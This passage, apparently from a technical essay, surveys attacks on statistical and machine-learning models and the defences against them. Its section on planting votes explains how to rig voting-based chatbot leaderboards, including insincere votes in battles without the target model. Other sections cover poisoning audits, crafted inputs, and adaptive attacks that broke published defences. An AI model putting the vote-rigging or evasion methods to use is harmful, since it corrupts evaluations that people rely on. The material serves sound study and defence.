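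Every data set also has a most influential set of points, so finding one does not by itself indicate a problem. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) proposes a significance test that compares the influence of that set with what chance alone would produce. The test would help separate an odd household or a faulty record from the ordinary extremes of a large sample. But it could find nothing unusual in a leaderboard whose top place depends on two votes.

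Broderick and colleagues give a better reason to consider the worst case. People who drop out of a trial or refuse to answer a survey are not a random sample, and the population a policy affects always differs somewhat from the one studied. They advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely to apply to other populations. They also mention p-hacking, in which a researcher adjusts an analysis until it gives a desired result. A researcher who chooses which records to exclude is acting much like the attacker in the worst-case calculation.

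Worst-case deletion is therefore a reasonable measure of exposure to biased selection but a poor measure of sampling error, which standard errors already cover. It is also an imperfect test for an attacked leaderboard, because outsiders can add votes but usually cannot delete them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched the same 57,477 votes and changed the leader by deleting five, reversing three or adding nine. Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions, so these numbers may not be the minimum. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, counting a change of places only if the models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many vote changes on average.

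An audit can also consider only the records an attacker could realistically add. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) looks for the worst set of records that someone could append to a study, with a limit on how many can come from each source. If the limits are nested, for example by contributor, site and network, and the rest of the analysis is held fixed, the audit can easily find the exact worst set by going through candidate records from most to least harmful and accepting each one that stays within all the limits. The audit measures vulnerability to poisoning but cannot show whether poisoning has taken place.

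### Planting votes

An attacker who wants to promote a model on a real leaderboard has to recognise it, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. The obvious strategy is to vote for the model whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculated that 126 such votes would raise a model from 129th place to 128th on a simulated leaderboard, and 1,246 would raise it to 79th. An attacker who identified models with 90 per cent rather than perfect accuracy would still need only 1,383 votes to reach 79th place.

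These figures understate the work involved. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that with more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in only about 1 per cent of battles. Raising it one place therefore takes more than 10,000 battles, most of them wasted because the model isn't in them. As with poisoned documents, the share of false data is a poor guide to how much work an attack takes.

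Min and colleagues found a way to use battles that don't include the target model. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. In the 70-vote example, a supporter of A who sees B against C can add 0.065 to A's lead by voting for C, ten times as much as a vote for A over C would add.

The study simulated this attack on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. When the attacker identified every model correctly, 20,000 planted votes raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for the obvious strategy. The study reports that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

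One version of the attack needs less information, using only the scores on the public leaderboard. It still raised the target model six places when half the battles involved models the attacker could not identify. It also raised the target six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gains by only about one place.

Min and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models had written an answer, and it was right about 79 per cent of the time. In a more realistic simulation with those 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attack raised the target model by an average of five places when the attacker could see the past votes and three when only the public scores were available.

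Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain these weaknesses using the Borda count, an old voting system that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others. If every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the order of total wins, as in a Borda count. Political theorists have long known that voters can manipulate a Borda count by voting insincerely about their favourite's rivals. In tests on about 100,000 LMArena votes, planting fewer than 2,000 votes often moved a model up two or three places.

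The Borda count can also be exploited without false votes. A company can enter copies of a model that loses to its own but beats its rivals. Ten copies of such a model raised one contestant from 19th place to 4th. Someone can also ask questions only in a language their favourite model handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues found that combining the attacks could raise a model by up to 45 places.

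### Defences against planted votes

By early 2025, Chatbot Arena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, removed duplicate prompts and discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. Min and colleagues, who had reported their attack to the site in September 2024, tested three further defences.

In one crude attack, the attacker abstains unless the target model appears. Suspending users who chose the same option 100 times in a row removed 80 per cent of the gain from this attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes cast when the target is absent.

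A statistical test for users whose votes differ from the normal pattern caught some of the stronger attacks. But when the attacker made about 20 per cent of the votes look normal, the test caught only 20 per cent of the attacks, and the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of the gain. The version of the attack that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without this change.

The third defence resembles outlier rejection. It discards a new vote if the losing model had more than, say, a 70 per cent chance of winning based on past scores. The strongest attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a looser limit of 90 per cent. The filter also discards honest votes, because honest upsets look like planted ones. If it were applied to all the votes in the 70-vote example, it would delete all three of C's wins, and C's fitted score would fall without limit.

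Huang and colleagues list other proposed defences, including authentication and limits on how often each user can vote. These make each vote harder to plant instead of trying to recognise planted votes afterwards. That greatly hinders a large attack, but an attacker may need only a handful of votes to change a close race at the top.

### Regression in which lying does not pay

Another kind of protection removes the reason to lie. Suppose everyone's predictor values are public, and each participant reports one response and wants the fitted line to pass as close as possible to their true response.

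Under least squares, a participant can pull the fitted line closer to their true response by exaggerating it. In the six-point example from the beginning, suppose the last participant's true response is 14 instead of 11.9. If they report 14, the line passes through 13.04 at their predictor value, but if they report 15.83, it passes through 14.

With least absolute deviations, exaggerating doesn't help them. The line passes through 12.1 whether they report 14, 15.83 or a million. If they report less than 12.1, the line moves further from 14 or stays where it is.

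The reason is that the other five responses determine an interval, here from 11.6 to 12.1. Let F(v) be the smallest sum of absolute residuals that a line can achieve on the other data points if it passes through v at the last predictor value. Least absolute deviations chooses v to minimise

F(v) + |v − reported response|

F is convex, so its slope never decreases as v rises. The second term has a slope of −1 below the reported response and +1 above it. If the report lies in the interval where F's slope is between −1 and +1, the line passes through it exactly. Otherwise, the line passes through the nearer end of that interval. A participant who reports truthfully therefore gets either the value they want or the nearest one available, and can't do better by lying. When several lines are equally good, the tie-breaking rule has to preserve this property.

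*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) studies regressions of this kind, which economists call strategyproof. It extends resistant lines, an older family of robust fits, from one predictor to several.

The guarantee applies only to people who want the line to fit their own response well, so it does not stop an attacker who wants to damage the line. By changing only the last response, however, the attacker can move the slope only between 1.90 and 2.00, a much narrower range than Huber's fit allowed. Least absolute deviations, like Huber's fit, gives no protection if the attacker can falsify the last predictor instead.

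## Crafted inputs at prediction time: a threat robust fitting does not address

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still submit a crafted input once the model is in use. In the six-point example, overstating the predictor by 1 raised the predicted response by 1.98. With a single predictor, the attacker must misstate its value by a large amount to cause a large change in the prediction. With a thousand predictors, the attacker can instead change each one by an amount too small to notice.

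### The largest error an attacker can cause

Suppose a linear model with coefficients β predicts x·β for an input x (each predictor times its coefficient, added up), and the correct response is y. If the attacker adds a change Δ to the input, the error becomes

y − (x + Δ)·β = (y − x·β) − Δ·β

The attacker therefore wants Δ·β to be as large as possible, with the opposite sign to the error the model would have made anyway. If the change can have a size of at most ε, the largest possible value is ε‖β‖\*. Here ‖β‖\* is the dual norm of the coefficients, which means the largest value of Δ·β over all changes of size 1. The worst squared error is

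(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖\*)²

In this formula, ε is the size of a change, not a share of the data. The dual norm depends on how we measure that size.

| Limit on the attacker | Dual norm |
|---|---|
| No predictor changes by more than ε | Sum of the absolute coefficients |
| The change has a Euclidean length (root of the sum of squares) of at most ε | Euclidean length of the coefficients |
| The absolute changes add up to at most ε | Largest absolute coefficient |

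The fitting method affects this error only through the coefficients, and on clean data the usual methods produce nearly the same ones. For the six clean points, least squares and Huber's fit both give a slope of 1.98, and LTS gives 1.96 if it keeps four points. An attacker who can move a predictor by 0.5 can add 0.99 to the error of the first two fits and 0.98 to the error of LTS. Robust fitting does not prevent this attack because it aims to recover the correct coefficients despite bad data, and the attack works even when the coefficients are correct.

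Scoring errors with a more forgiving loss does not help either. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to any convex loss that grows with the absolute residual, including Huber's, and the attacker's best change is the same for all of them.

### A thousand small changes

Suppose a model has 1,000 standardised predictors, or features, and every coefficient is 0.01 or −0.01. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs every feature, most of the effects cancel out, and the prediction typically moves by

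0.1 × 0.01 × √1000 = 0.03

An attacker can move every feature by the same 0.1, up where the coefficient is positive and down where it is negative. Nothing cancels, and the prediction moves by

0.1 × 0.01 × 1000 = 1.0

The attack has about 32 (√1000) times the effect of the noise, although both changes have a Euclidean length of about 3.2 and differ only in direction. The noise would have to fall about 32 standard deviations from its mean to have the same effect.

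If the features are independent, the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the attack can move a prediction from −0.5 to 0.5 without either value looking odd. The altered input would not look odd either, because the attack moves a typical input from 31.6 to about 31.8 units from the centre of the data, and the distances of clean inputs have a standard deviation of 0.7.

The factor of √1000 requires coefficients of equal size. This attacker can move the prediction much less when the model relies on only a few features. If ten features had coefficients of 0.1 and the rest had zero, random noise would still move the prediction by 0.03, but the attack would move it by only 0.1.

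### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a model for crafted inputs by fitting it to the worst permitted version of each training input. For most models this requires a search for that version at every step. In linear regression, the formula for the worst error makes the search unnecessary, and the analyst can simply minimise

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ·β| + ε‖β‖\*)²

Writing rᵢ for the residual and expanding the square gives

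rᵢ² + 2ε|rᵢ| × ‖β‖\* + ε²‖β‖\*²

The first term is least squares, and the other two penalise large coefficients. If the attacker can change each feature only by a limited amount, ‖β‖\* is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is also the LASSO penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with the LASSO on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables. As they increased ε in adversarial training and the penalty in the LASSO, the coefficients followed almost indistinguishable paths. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, adversarial training resembles ridge regression.

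In the example above, the model with 1,000 small coefficients and the one with ten larger ones have the same ridge penalty, because each model's squared coefficients add up to 0.1. Their absolute coefficients add up to 10 and 1, so only the LASSO penalty shows that the first model is ten times as vulnerable to an attacker who can change every feature slightly.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, had already proved an exact link. Write X for the table of training inputs, with one column per feature, and let an attacker add a column of changes δⱼ to feature j, with a Euclidean length of at most cⱼ. For any coefficients, the largest possible length of the list of residuals is

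‖y − Xβ‖ + Σ cⱼ|βⱼ|

The total cannot be larger, because the changes add Σ βⱼδⱼ to the residuals and no term of that sum is longer than cⱼ|βⱼ|. The attacker reaches this limit by aligning every δⱼ with the existing residual vector and choosing its sign to make the residual vector longer. If all the cⱼ are equal, minimising this worst case is equivalent to LASSO with a different penalty weight.

Xu and colleagues limit the total change to each feature over the whole data set, so their attacker could apply all of it to one row. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the change to each row, which better describes an attacker who submits one crafted input at a time.

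Both papers call this kind of problem robust regression, which is confusing because the protection is quite different from that of LTS. For example, Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover the attack on the warfarin doses, which badly misled LASSO by adding whole rows with false responses. Xu and colleagues also prove that LASSO lacks algorithmic stability, a different kind of robustness in which no single training row has much effect on the result.

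Adversarial training can do little when the response depends strongly on one predictor. In the six-point example, allowing for changes of up to 1 in each predictor value lowers the slope only from 1.98 to 1.96. An allowance of 1.5 lowers it to 1.6, and with an allowance of 1.97 or more the best line is flat. False predictor values cannot change the predictions of a flat line, because it predicts the same response for every value.

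### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The flat line is an extreme case of a tradeoff that Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) worked out exactly in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They assume independent, normally distributed features and a limit on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change. Even with unlimited data, no model can minimize both ordinary error and error under attack. Each of the best compromises multiplies all the correct coefficients by the same factor, which is below 1.

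For example, suppose the features explain half of the variance of the response, and the attacker can shift the correct model's predictions by half a standard deviation of the noise. The table follows from Javanmard and colleagues' formulas, with the noise variance set to 1.

| Size of the coefficients, compared with the correct ones | Ordinary squared error | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
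| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, a model with the correct coefficients does slightly worse than one that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average. Halving the coefficients gives close to the best protection, but raises the ordinary error by almost a quarter. Shrinking them by a tenth gives about 40 per cent of the possible improvement and raises the ordinary error by only 1 per cent.

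*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern more generally. When ε is small, the extra ordinary error grows with the square of ε. This extra error also depends on how many features the model uses. In one of the paper's examples, with many equally relevant features, it is highest when the model includes about half of them. The paper's adversarial influence function is the rate at which the fitted coefficients change as ε increases from zero, which is different from Lai and Bayraktar's.

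Javanmard and colleagues show that when a model has more coefficients than training rows, moderate adversarial training lowers the error on ordinary inputs, because shrinking the coefficients also reduces overfitting. The benefit fades with more data and has almost disappeared at ten rows per coefficient, where a larger ε soon makes the model worse on ordinary inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that, with more coefficients than rows, adversarial training gives the same result for every ε below a certain threshold. That result is the model with the smallest dual norm among all those that fit every training point exactly. They also found that the best ε for training is not always the one the attacker will use.

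### Before the fit and after it

Adversarial training belongs to a wider approach called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which looks for a model that does well on any population within some distance of the one that produced the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* contrasts DRO with classical robust statistics by whether the modeller or the adversary moves first.

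In robust statistics, the contamination comes before the fit. The analyst can look at the corrupted data and try to undo the damage, which leads to an optimistic calculation:

minimise over β, and also over the possible clean distributions Q, the average loss under Q

LTS and TRIM work this way, since they choose the trusted data points along with the coefficients. In DRO, the shift comes after the fit, when the analyst can no longer react, so the calculation is pessimistic:

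minimise over β the largest average loss under any possible future distribution Q

The two calculations can move an estimate in opposite directions. The mean of the ten sleep differences is 1.58. An optimist who trusts only half of the patients keeps the five whose values agree best and gets 1.24. A pessimist expects the next population to resemble whichever five patients fit worst and gets 1.76. The patient with a difference of 4.6 has no influence on the optimist's estimate and more influence on the pessimist's than on the mean.

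An analyst who wrongly assumes the data are clean can therefore make things worse with DRO, since it gives extra weight to the points that fit badly, which may be the false ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses both problems together, using a model in which an attacker contaminates the training data and the population then shifts between training and use. A company that takes both its training data and its later inputs from outsiders faces both threats.

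Attacks at prediction time weaken the claim that robust statistics already covers attackers. A breakdown point or an error bound limits how far corrupted training data can move the coefficients. Even if such data could not move them at all, someone could still submit a crafted input to the fitted model. These guarantees were never meant to cover such inputs, but a person who reads "robust to 40 per cent corruption" may well assume that they do.

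### Random and chosen noise in neural networks

The factor of √d, where d is the number of features, also applies at least approximately to neural networks, although they are not linear. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed this for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. A crafted input has to cross the classifier's decision boundary, which separates inputs assigned to one category from those assigned to another.

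The shortest way to cross a classifier's decision boundary is to move straight towards its nearest point. In d dimensions, a random direction runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of each step leads towards it. To alter the predicted category, random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the smallest change an attacker could choose. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for other kinds of noise.

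Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker with partial control, who can choose freely among m random directions. This attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as large as the smallest possible. Controlling 1 per cent of the directions therefore reduces the factor from √d to 10. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, √d is about 400.

They tested this formula on four combinations of network and image collection, with m ranging from d down to a hundredth of d. On average, the changes needed were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. They also altered a photograph using only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

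### Are noise errors and crafted errors the same problem?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw a different lesson from the same geometry. They argue that crafted inputs need no special explanation, because the mistakes a model makes in random noise already imply them. If noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier err at a rate μ, the nearest error is at a distance of

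−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. The small images in CIFAR10 consist of 3,072 numbers, so noise of this strength typically moves an image by 5.54. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 after random changes of that size must therefore make an error within a change less than a twentieth as large.

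Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several networks, and most images came close to the linear prediction. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of many noisy copies of one image wrong, at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For that distance to reach 0.5 with σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise would have to fall below about one in 3.5 million. Training methods in 2019 fell far short of this. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR10 images reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training images, but only 77.5 per cent on new ones with the same noise.

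The link between resisting random noise and resisting crafted changes also holds partly in practice. Adversarial training made networks more accurate in random noise, and training on noisy images gave some protection against crafted changes. A set of published defences that researchers had already broken did not improve accuracy in noise at all, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness. But adversarial training did not help with all accidental changes, and on images with severely altered contrast it lowered accuracy from 85 to 55 per cent.

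Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and crafted errors on an artificial image task in which they knew the correct boundary between categories. Ordinary errors occurred near that boundary, on images that people also found hard, while crafted errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only changes that produced another realistic image for the task, 90 per cent of the crafted errors disappeared, and most of the rest were on hard images.

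Ford and colleagues make a good case that the errors have a common source, but the two threats are not equal. The classifier in their example fails on 1 per cent of noisy inputs and on every input an attacker chooses well. A high error rate in noise is good evidence that a model is insecure, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is secure, because an attacker needs to find only one of the remaining errors.

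### Turning tolerance of noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses the link in the defender's favour. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, asks an ordinary classifier to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with a Euclidean length below

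R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer, where p₁ is the probability of the most common category and p₂ that of the runner-up. With two categories, this simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and 99 per cent of the noisy copies get the same answer, R is 1.16.

This is the same distance that Ford and colleagues derived, but here it is a lower bound instead of an upper one. Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by finding the ordinary classifier that, for a given p₁, makes the smoothed answer easiest to change. That classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A linear classifier that gives the same answer on 99 per cent of noisy copies has its boundary 2.33σ away, and every other classifier with the same p₁ is at least as safe once it is smoothed. In practice, the defender estimates p₁ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has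 a small chance of being wrong.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, where random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. In the next table, guaranteed accuracy is the approximate share of images that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change up to the given length.

| Length of the change | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy | σ of the noise |
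|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 0–255 scale, or a single pixel by the full 255. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls.

Unlike many defences, smoothing comes with a proof that covers every attacker within the stated limit, including one who knows the method. But it does not help linear regression, because averaging a linear prediction over noise leaves it exactly the same. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing also leaves a linear classifier unchanged.

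### Testing against attackers who adapt

For a linear model, the formula gives the worst error exactly, so researchers don't have to search for the strongest attack. For a neural network without a certificate, they can only try attacks and report accuracy under the strongest one they find. The standard search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the size limit. If the search fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

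Many defences looked effective because they were tested with weak searches for crafted inputs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting crafted inputs. Later researchers examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, found that seven worked only by hiding the gradients that attackers use to choose their steps, and circumvented all seven. Another group broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. In each case the researchers adapted their attacks to the defence.

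Researchers have since adopted stricter tests. A popular one is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each search has finished. One of the four, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so hiding a model's gradients does not defeat it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that the measured performance of many supposedly reliable models fell significantly under this stricter testing.

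A fixed set of attacks still does not adapt to each new defence. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Its defence helps a model spot faulty products in photographs. The researchers tested it with a standard search and with an adaptive attack that accounts for every part of the defence, including its random shifts of the image. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The scores measure how well the model separates faulty products from good ones, with 100 being perfect and 50 no better than chance.

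| Collection of product images | No attack | Standard search | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 89.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 76.3 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The paper attributes the lower scores to the attacker's better information rather than to a failure of the defence. That seems fair on MVTec-AD, but on MPDD the model keeps little of its ability.

Adversarial training has held up best in practice, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it works poorly for large models, lowers ordinary accuracy, and protects only against the type of change used in training. The guarantees from smoothing take a lot of computing and usually cover only the smallest of the changes a person would fail to notice. The paper concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

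Protection against one type of change is little evidence of protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of these for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses special examples, called canaries, at the training stage to probe a model's worst-case behaviour, and reports systematic weaknesses that the standard tests had missed.
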